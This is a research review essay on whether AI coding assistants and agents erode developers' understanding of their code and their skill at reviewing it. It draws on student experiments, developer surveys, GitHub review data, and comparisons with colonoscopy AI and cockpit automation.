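The six students who asked the agent to explain the code did not score higher on comprehension. They averaged 63.5%, about the same as the 65.4% average of those who pasted in the task's criteria. The nine who restated the criteria in code terms did best, averaging 74.3%. One of them, for example, told the agent to put the status message in a paragraph tag under the page's main heading.

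Rinja and colleagues would count that message as executive because it gives an instruction rather than asking a question, even though the student who wrote it had already decided how to structure that part of the page. They would count "Explain the whole project" as instrumental, although someone can send it without having thought about the code. Six and nine students are too few to show which kind of prompt is better, but these examples show that an instruction can require more understanding than a question.

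People in both experiments had some idea of how well they knew their code, since those who said they understood it better did better on the tests. This is more encouraging than the Turkish mathematics experiment, in which students with an ordinary AI chat didn't notice that they had learned less. But of the 33 Rostock participants who rated their understanding, 18 rated their handwritten and AI-built programs the same. The agent users in the American experiment recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

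### Adding to an existing program

Developers often have to change large programs that other people wrote. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a sports application with about 3,800 lines of code. The students added the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions in a chat. For each feature, they had 30 minutes and then answered questions about how the application worked.

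With Copilot, the students passed 7.2 of 13 automated tests on average, compared with 4.2 without it, and they finished the first part of the task in half the time. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but scored only 5 out of 15 on the comprehension questions.

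All the students used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little. That familiarity may have hidden a loss of understanding, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect. With 15 students, the experiment could also have missed a drop of ten percentage points. Scores were low in both conditions. After working without AI for half an hour, students could answer only about half the questions, so AI is not the only reason people know little about a large program.

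Qiao and colleagues then compared the eight students who scored highest after using Copilot with the other seven. The higher scorers switched from writing code to looking at code 4.7 times as often (about 11 times per session, compared with two). "Writing" includes pasting in or accepting Copilot's code. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. Checking a change within the surrounding code may teach people more about a program than reading Copilot's replies about it. Or students who were already better programmers may have checked more and needed the replies less.

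In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also studied people changing unfamiliar code. With 21 participants, they found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. However, one group, which they call "AI-steered", did well only with AI, and struggled with comprehension and with later tasks that required applying what they had learned. Looking only at averages can miss such people, but an experiment this small can't show whether AI made them dependent or whether weaker programmers let AI direct their work.

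These studies lasted a few hours at most, but *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) describes how 14 students in four teams built web applications in a course at the Osaka Institute of Technology. The instructors encouraged the students to use agents and asked each of them every week to explain the code they had contributed.

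In one week, three of the teams used AI heavily and their understanding dropped. Most teams improved again the following week, some while still using AI heavily. The instructors think that students they had caught not understanding their code went back and studied it. The course had no comparison group, and AI use had no statistically clear relationship with understanding over the whole course. But a recovery within a week looks much more like students catching up on code they hadn't understood (cognitive debt) than rebuilding a lost skill.

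### How often people read the code

Participants in the Rostock experiment had to read their code closely, and they knew it contained errors. People who work with an agent may never open the files. For *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues recorded 11 students during two 20-minute sessions. In one, the students used Copilot's chat, which proposed changes for them to apply, and in the other they used the agent in the code editor Cursor, which edited the files itself. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar program in the other.

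The researchers divided each session into cycles, which ran from one prompt to the next. On their own projects, students read code in 73% of cycles with the chat and 29% with the agent. On the unfamiliar program, they did so in 62% and 34%. They checked the running application more often with the agent than with the chat. Their most common pattern with the agent was to check the application right after a prompt, without reading the code or the agent's account of what it had done.

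Some of this difference is built into the tools, because a person who has to apply a change usually has to open the file. Schutz and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, so they can't show that students who read less code understood less. They cite Balepur and colleagues for the claim that agent users were less able to extend their code, but Balepur and colleagues found no significant difference. Still, someone who checks only the running application can miss a lot, as the shop developer would if she stopped once the product page loaded again.

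The students also wore headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The signals suggested more mental effort with the agent than with the chat, and less interest in the outcome. This is weak evidence about how people feel when they use agents, because the headset readings are noisy and the researchers ran no statistical tests on them. But it is consistent with the possibility that supervising an agent is tiring even for someone who reads little code.

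The simple model of catching errors gives a rough idea of how much reading matters. Suppose a developer inspects the relevant code as often as these students read code on their own projects, and recognises 80% of the errors she inspects, as the Rostock participants did in AI-built code. She would catch about 58 of every 100 errors with the chat and 23 with the agent. If she used the chat but knew the code as well as if she had written it by hand, she would catch about 65. The figures come from different experiments, and a developer can read some code during a cycle without inspecting the faulty line. But the difference between the chat and the agent is so large that failing to read the code is probably a bigger problem than knowing it less well.

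### From one small program to overseeing AI

Overseeing AI often means judging unfamiliar code. The Rostock participants did this fairly well, finding two thirds of the errors in the unseen program in about four minutes. General skill helped them a great deal. For each point higher that participants rated their own programming ability on a five-point scale, they took about 37% less time per error. A developer could therefore know little about the programs she builds with AI and still be good at reviewing unfamiliar code. None of these experiments tested whether heavy AI use weakens that skill over time.

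In other ways, these experiments may make oversight look too easy. The Rostock programs consisted mainly of a single function, shown beside a description of what it should do, so anyone who compares the two can see a reversed condition. But the shop's faulty line looks sensible even to a skilled reader of code who doesn't know how the rest of the program uses the result. So cognitive debt probably matters more in large programs, as several Rostock participants expected.

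The AI tools were also much weaker than current ones. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could increase cognitive debt, because people would have fewer mistakes to correct and so less contact with the code. It could also reduce the debt by writing code closer to what developers expect. Five of their participants thought making mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for the planted errors, which supports the first possibility. Current agents can take on work that would take a skilled developer a day or more, leaving far more code to review than any of these experiments did.

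Most participants were students, and they answered questions about code they had recently finished. People also forget code they wrote by hand, so the advantage of having written it themselves may shrink over the following months. If it does, a developer who returns to a function after a year may know it little better than if AI had written it, unless she also learned the reasons for its design.

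## Surveys and observation of professional developers who review AI-written code

Most professional developers say they check AI-written code, but far fewer say they read all of it. In one survey, half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. Many also worry that developers' skills are declining. None of the surveys tested anyone's skill, so they are better evidence of how closely developers check code than of whether developers have become worse at judging it.

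### Code review before AI

Reviewers had trouble understanding code long before AI wrote it. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird described how people at Microsoft reviewed one another's changes. They watched and interviewed 17 reviewers, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Forty-four percent of the programmers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out small slips in logic, such as a wrong condition. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making code more readable or deleting unused parts.

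Reviewers said the hardest part was understanding a change and the reason for it, and they rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. Unfamiliar files took longer to review for 91% of them. Most also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. In the online shop, a reviewer who has never seen the product page might suggest a better variable name in the ratings function but miss that returning zero will push every new product to the bottom of the list.

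Code review was therefore never a dependable way to catch subtle faults. Earlier reviewers also approved code they did not fully understand, but they could usually ask its author. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. When an agent writes the code, the developer who prompted it may not know why it looks the way it does. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, and 16 described difficulty working out the reasons behind AI-written code.

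### Help-seeking at work

The psychologist Arie Nadler distinguishes autonomous help-seeking, in which people want to manage alone next time, from dependent help-seeking, in which they want the problem solved now. These are close to instrumental and executive help-seeking, respectively, and researchers have applied the distinction to employees.

Bamberger and Geller (2011), in *The Impact of Help-Seeking on Individual Task Performance*, followed new staff at four call centres of an Israeli telecommunications company. After a month in the job, the staff rated how well statements about each kind of help-seeking described them. Six months later, the 110 who remained in the analysis reported how much they asked each colleague for help, and company records showed how many calls they handled per hour.

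The amount of help people asked for had no overall relationship with their performance. People who asked for more help handled more calls if they had a strong autonomous tendency or a weak dependent one. Among everyone else, asking for more help made no clear difference. The two tendencies were only weakly opposed, with a correlation of −0.20, so the same employee can want an explanation at one time and a quick answer at another.

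Calls per hour mostly measures speed, and a fast agent may give bad advice. After Bamberger and Geller controlled for other factors, a strong autonomous tendency was by itself associated with fewer calls. They suggest that people who try to learn more than the job requires can fall behind in such standardised work, and that dependent help-seeking may sometimes be the better choice, for example in a military trauma unit where there is no time to teach. A developer whose shop has stopped taking orders faces similar but less severe time pressure.

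One explanation for the drawbacks of dependent help-seeking is that colleagues tire of repeated requests, so the person has to spend more time asking or turn to someone less able. With an AI tool, there is no colleague to tire, and asking again takes seconds. A dependent developer could therefore maintain high output for years, and an employer who looked only at output would see nothing wrong.

### What developers say they check

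Three surveys from 2026 asked developers how they check AI-written code. Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh before their interviews. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (*Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 2026) surveyed 116 people there, 13 of them students. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) kept responses from 203 users of coding agents, most of them in the United States, after discarding nearly two thirds of submissions for reasons such as missing answers, duplication and suspiciously fast completion.

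| Survey | Own checking | Use automated or unit tests | Rely on review by another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | 89.8% always or often verify | 46% | 33% |
| Latif and colleagues | 25% thoroughly read every line before running it | 27% | 21% |
| Wu and colleagues | 56% inspect the lines a change adds and removes | 38% | 21% |

The first two surveys drew on similar groups of people, so most of the gap between 89.8% and 25% probably comes from differences in the questions. Someone who loads the product page and sees that it no longer crashes can honestly say she verified the fix, so "verify" is too broad a word to show whether anyone exercised the ability to oversee code. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, another 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away.

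Of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed, 53% said they focused on understanding the approach behind a change, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. One developer Jahan and colleagues interviewed had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and still hadn't opened every file after two weeks of review. Reading all of it in ten eight-hour days would require a pace of about 800 lines an hour.

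Half of the agent users said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Among the surveys' findings, this is the clearest sign of executive help-seeking without later questioning. But people also review colleagues' code without fully understanding it, as Microsoft's reviewers did before AI, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask how often that happens.

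Developers may be stricter about AI-written code that someone else submits. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are code changes submitted for others to review. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They were also more likely to withhold approval if they remained unsure, and cared more about reasoning through the change independently than about tests or explanations. These are self-reports, which may not match what developers do. A developer can also more easily reject a colleague's pull request than discard her own agent's work just before a deadline.

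In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 115 of 116 people said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The researchers did not ask the same question about human-written code, and most experienced developers would probably say they had accepted subtle bugs there too. People who said they read code more carefully reported fewer such bugs in AI-written code, with a correlation of −0.53. Careful reading may have caught the bugs, but people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer failures.

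### Worries about losing skill

In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 64.2% of respondents ticked "skill degradation" when asked which problems they had experienced because of AI-generated code. The researchers say this does not establish a measurable change in developers' ability.

The wording probably raised the figure, because people could tick the box based on what they had seen in colleagues. One respondent described team members who solved fewer problems themselves. When Latif and colleagues asked people whether their own skills were eroding, 28.4% agreed. The two samples differ in other ways, but people often notice a decline more easily in other people than in themselves.

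In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 64.2% of respondents also said AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. The two answers are compatible, since a developer can learn a new library and become slower at tracing bugs in the same year, but they don't show which effect is larger. There is also reason to distrust both answers, because the Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less.

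One interviewee, who admitted sometimes releasing AI-generated code without adequate review, said "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". Another said that when a problem came up, they now thought first about how to explain it to the AI instead of how to solve it. That habit could lead to skill decay, but someone who thinks first of the prompt may still be able to solve the problem.

### Work beyond a developer's own skill

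AI also gives developers code to review in areas they never learned. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. They analysed 331 answers, using three AI models supervised by two researchers to sort them.

In 24.2% of the answers, developers described work beyond their skill, knowledge or capacity. One had set up deployment pipelines, which put new versions of a program into use, despite previously lacking the skills. Another, who used to work only on the parts of a system that users don't see, could now work on all of it. The 24.2% is too high as an estimate of how many lack the skill to judge their code, because it includes people who had simply run more projects at once or written better English.

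The more likely harm for these developers is that they never develop the skill. Someone who has never built a deployment pipeline has no such skill to lose, and she can't review the agent's version as an expert would. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, if she takes the time to understand the solution, she can judge the next one herself. If she keeps approving work without understanding it, she may become what they call a "hollow orchestrator", who still has the job of directing the work but can no longer follow what she approves.

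The survey doesn't show how many developers are hollow orchestrators, because its question was only about what AI made possible. But one respondent described the fear behind the idea. This developer relied on knowledge of the field to catch things the AI made up, and worried that as the knowledge went stale, "the chances that I miss something increase".

Of the 20 interviewees in Bangladesh, 19 told Jahan and colleagues that they gained some understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, most often by asking an AI tool for explanations. One did his own research and built a small trial project. Three others had begun by delegating directly and later changed their approach. But one interviewee had built a whole project with unfamiliar technology and could check only how the project behaved. Interviewees may also have given the answers they thought a responsible developer should give.

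### What usage records show

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed public records of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. They found that projects merged pull requests written by AI agents (made them part of the program) several times faster than human-written ones. The agent-written ones also attracted less discussion, even allowing for their length.

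Whether this oversight is getting weaker depends on the measure. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. But Agarwal and colleagues cite another study that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. These trends could both be real if more projects began to require a review while individual reviewers put less effort into each one.

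Researchers must also decide who counts as an independent reviewer. Suppose the shop's developer tells an agent to fix the crash, and the agent submits a pull request that she reads and approves. Her approval is an independent review if the agent counts as the author, but not if she does, because nobody else has checked the change. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether independent review appears more or less common for agent-written changes than for human-written ones.

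In one study, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. For judging oversight, it is better to count this developer as the author of the change, because a developer who asked the agent only to stop a crash will tend to check only that the crash has stopped.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could be because reviewers were more careful, the code was worse, or an agent's quick replies made it easy to ask for another correction.

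None of these records shows whether anyone read the code. A reviewer can study a change for an hour, find nothing wrong and leave only an approval, which looks the same as one given after ten seconds. Comments are also a poor measure of faults caught, since even before AI only about one in seven was about a defect.

Coding agents often ask permission before acting, so records of how users respond are another source of evidence. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of sessions with its agent Claude Code. Compared with new users, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped approving each step and begun watching for signs of trouble instead, which could be better supervision than repeatedly clicking "yes".

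A developer who interrupts an agent has noticed something, but may still be unable to judge the result. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who stopped his agent partway through because its reasoning had gone wrong, but who afterwards couldn't find a small bug in the finished code.

Developers who read code carefully also don't always check an agent's actions carefully before approving them. Some actions, such as deleting data or opening a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the code. Among agent users who said they carefully reviewed nearly all their generated code, 61% often let some type of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Users who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't, even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

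### Watching developers explain their code

The closest look at professional developers' understanding comes from Latif and colleagues, who watched developers build a small web application with their own AI tools in 14 sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Partway through each session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the program.

Three developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others were just as quick, although they had typed almost none of their code. Their teams had given the agent a file of instructions that made it arrange every program the way the team was used to, so they knew where to look. Three people couldn't find the relevant code.

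Latif and colleagues conclude that how quickly developers found the code depended on what they had written or deliberately read, not on seniority. But the three who couldn't find it were all among the five junior participants. Two of those three had checked their programs almost entirely through the user interface, without reading the code. Being junior didn't always make people slow, since one of the quickest developers was an intern, but the sessions can't separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of not reading the code.

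The two developers who relied on team conventions are an exception to the idea that people must write code to know it. They could find their way around an unfamiliar program because it followed a layout they already knew. This understanding is limited. A developer can know where the ratings function must be without knowing that it returns zero, although knowing where to look makes the function much easier to check.

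### Professional reviewers compared with students

The evidence from students applies to professional developers only to the extent that their situations are similar. None of these surveys or records compares students and professionals on the same code, so the table gives the basis for each difference.

| | Students | Professional reviewers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Work set for learning | A working program | Inferred from the setting |
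| Prior knowledge | Usually little | From decades to almost none, depending on the program | Reported in surveys |
| Accountability | A grade | Blame for faults that reach customers | Reported, but its effect on checking is inferred |
| Time pressure | Deadlines on small tasks | Deadlines, and more code than they can read | Reported in surveys and interviews |
| Who checks afterwards | Tests and a teacher | Tests, sometimes a colleague, then customers | Measured on GitHub, otherwise reported |
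| When mistakes come back | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to never | Inferred from individual accounts |

Employers usually want the program itself, but professional developers sometimes code to learn. When Wu and colleagues asked agent users why they chose to work without an agent, 51% said they did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

Prior knowledge is probably the professionals' biggest advantage. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 21 of the 41 people with at least eight years of programming experience said they thoroughly read every line, compared with 8 of the 72 with less experience. The experienced developers may read more because they have seen more things go wrong, or because reviewing is a larger part of their job. Prior knowledge helps less when professionals delegate work in an area new to them.

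Feeling responsible for code evidently isn't enough to stop professional developers from approving it without fully understanding it. One Microsoft developer told Choudhuri and colleagues, "I'm the gatekeeper of my development work", and 46% of agent users worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Yet in the same survey, half of the developers sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. A change can also go unread if the author expects the reviewer to read it and the reviewer assumes that the author already has.

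Time pressure, by contrast, discourages careful review. One survey respondent in Bangladesh told Jahan and colleagues about releasing AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. Wu and colleagues found that developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand (a correlation of 0.21). University of Illinois' *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (2021) describes research linking different kinds of stress at work to autonomous and dependent help-seeking. One of the researchers said the choice is often "driven by the situation they're facing at work". If so, a manager who wants developers to understand their code may achieve more by extending a deadline than by telling them to ask better questions.

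A professional's work should pass more checks than a student's, but in the three surveys only a fifth to a third of developers said they relied on another developer to check AI-written code. If no other developer checks the code, the customer is the last check, and a customer can report a page that crashes but has no reason to report that a new product appears last in a list.

Developers also learn only from the mistakes they find out about. One respondent in Bangladesh described duplicated code that caused intermittent faults for several weeks, and another team spent two days debugging an AI-written module before rewriting it. Those developers probably learned something about what to look for. A student whose program fails a test learns of the mistake within minutes, but a professional's mistake may surface a year later, and a colleague may have to deal with it.

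### Delegating familiar work and approving code unread

A developer who has written dozens of functions like the shop's can ask an agent for another, read its twelve lines in a minute and see that zero is the wrong answer. Her request is executive, but she knows enough to judge the result. The student experiments are weak evidence about her, because they mostly tested people on material they were still learning. Her risk is skill decay, since years of reading code without writing it could eventually make her worse at spotting faults.

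Another developer with the same experience approves the change because the agent's summary sounds sensible. One respondent to a survey by Latif and colleagues described merging a change after skimming it because the model had listed the difficult cases as handled, and wrote, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me". Experience doesn't help in such a case because the developer doesn't apply it to the code. Both developers might say that they "often" verify AI-written code, so surveys with questions only about verification would not distinguish them.

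It is unclear whether careful reviewing maintains the first developer's skill. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a random sample of 3,100 articles, blog posts and online discussions by practitioners and built a theory from the causes and effects these described. Some practitioners say that reviewing AI-written code teaches people to spot subtle bugs. Others say that people can only review what they know how to build, and that they forget how to build when they stop writing code. Reading every change may be enough practice if the first group is right, but she also needs to write some code if the second group is right.

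The theory also includes a feedback loop. When reviewers have more code than they can read, they skim, so they learn less from each review and know the program less well, which makes the next review harder. The loop is plausible, but it rests on opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims for others to test. They also describe an opposing effect, in which reviewers who have seen AI tools give inconsistent results become more suspicious and read more closely.

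Junior developers resemble students most closely, since many of their skills are still forming and AI can replace the practice that would develop them. One survey respondent described releasing code that "the AI basically wrote for me" in the first month of a job. In code review, the respondent couldn't explain why the code was structured as it was, and had to go back and learn it. This resemblance to students may persist beyond the junior years. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, people with four to seven years of experience were hardly more likely than beginners to read every line.

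Unlike most students with a chat assistant, the new developer had a colleague who asked why. Nearly everyone Bacchelli and Bird interviewed valued code review partly because people learned from it. If senior developers respond to the volume of AI-written code by skimming it or handing the review to another AI tool, junior developers may lose this teaching just as they stop learning from writing code themselves.

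## Loss of existing skill in medicine, aviation and translation

Nobody appears to have tested working developers without AI, followed them through months of using it, and then tested them again. It is therefore unknown whether using AI makes skilled developers worse at checking code, and the nearest evidence comes from other occupations. Pilots and doctors lose skills they stop practising, and pilots' ability to keep track of a flight seems to decline more easily than their ability to handle the controls. It is less clear that using AI has the same effect. Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after they began using an AI tool, but studies in Norway and Japan found no decline.

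### The missing study of developers

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most (82%) said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. This is evidence that they practised less, but Vella and Blincoe did not test their skill. The questionnaires also asked about skill development, though the paper leaves out those answers.

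*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users produced much more code and also deleted much more. Such logs can't show what these developers could do without AI.

Developers may also be getting less practice at finding faults. Of the 48 programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 29 said they stepped through code line by line in a debugger less often when working with AI, and three said they did so more often.

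Some papers describe skill decay as if researchers had already measured it. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as a sign that developers' abilities are eroding, but it measured how much people learned about a new library. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) discusses "skill atrophy" but quotes a warning from Anthropic about junior engineers whose skills never develop.

The missing study would also be hard to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own tasks, and randomly chose which ones they would do with AI and which without. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Any test of unaided skill risks losing the heaviest AI users in the same way, and they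 are the people whose skills are most likely to have declined.

METR found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI in early 2025. When some of the same developers took part again later, tasks took them an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more. Better tools probably explain most of the change, but the comparison would also shift in AI's favour if the developers had become slower without it.

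*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment that provides some evidence against skill loss. Less experienced developers produced more and better work when they didn't have ChatGPT. If they had come to depend on it, they should have produced less. But output on GitHub is a poor test of skill, and the result is weak evidence about experienced developers.

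### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation weakens skill comes from "Ironies of automation" (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants. A designer may automate a plant because human operators seem unreliable, but Bainbridge pointed out that the operator still has to do "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate" (quoted by the aviation site Inner Airmanship, 2018).

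In an automated plant, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform more like the novice, and will have to take over just when something unusual is happening. The easy work was also practice for the hard work, so automating the easy parts can make the difficult parts harder, a point that Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes from Bainbridge.

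The online shop's developer could end up in the same position. If an agent writes and repairs all the routine functions, she gets only the faults it can't fix, such as a payment that fails once in every thousand orders. After a year of this, she has to trace difficult bugs without any recent practice on easy ones.

Her position is worse than the plant operator's in one way. An alarm usually sounds when a plant drifts out of control, but nothing alerts her when an agent gives unrated products an average rating of zero, so she has to notice the problem herself before she can take over.

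Office workers can lose skills this way too. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is closer to programming than flying is, but the accountants had handed over those tasks completely, while a developer who reviews an agent's code still does part of the work.

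### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the tool only on some dates, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

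The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it.

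Other changes might explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with more room for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even when doctors used the AI tool, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance.

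Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. Another reason for doubt is that the doctors kept practising. They did at least 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not many fewer than in the first. If AI caused the drop, it more likely made them less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. In the simple model of catching errors, they would be inspecting less carefully but could still recognise an adenoma they looked at.

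In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the drop as "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at what the tool does well and give more attention to other tasks. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

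*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that had already begun. In it, 13 doctors did colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The outcome was the number of the 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

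| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the tool. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before they had the tool, though the true change could plausibly be anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%.

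The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the drop was in less serious growths, and the Norwegian study didn't count the smallest of these. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the tool, and may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool.

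A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and the doctors who had been best at it kept improving. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

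A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the tool, perhaps because its marks drew their attention to trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so the tool may not have caused the difference. But a code review tool that flags twenty untidy variable names could similarly distract a developer from the one line that loses orders.

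### What airline pilots kept and lost

Aviation researchers have studied skill loss for much longer. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, people learned to fly by instruments and then did not fly for four months. Afterwards, they could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at cognitive tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

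In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 airline pilots who still flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. The researchers took away different automated systems in a Boeing 747 simulator and recorded the pilots' errors.

The pilots' manual skills were mostly intact. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows a pilot how to steer) turned off. Yet when the pilots flew that way while approaching the airport area, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses.

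The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 set off the warning that a stall was near. Oversight also requires explaining and correcting a problem, which gave these pilots more trouble than noticing it.

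Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their cognitive skills. If the same is true of developers, reviewing code carefully would be useful practice. But weaker navigators may just be more easily distracted. The experiment also had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much their skills had declined.

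Pilots' manual flying skills can also fade without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, so a developer with twenty years of programming experience may still lose debugging skill after a year of hardly using it.

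Checking code is almost entirely cognitive, like the skills that pilots lost more easily. Writing a program also means keeping track of what has happened and what must come next, so it has more in common with navigating than with holding an aircraft steady. Malouf's experience therefore need not contradict this pattern, even though he kept his knowledge of software architecture and lost the ability to write out a solution.

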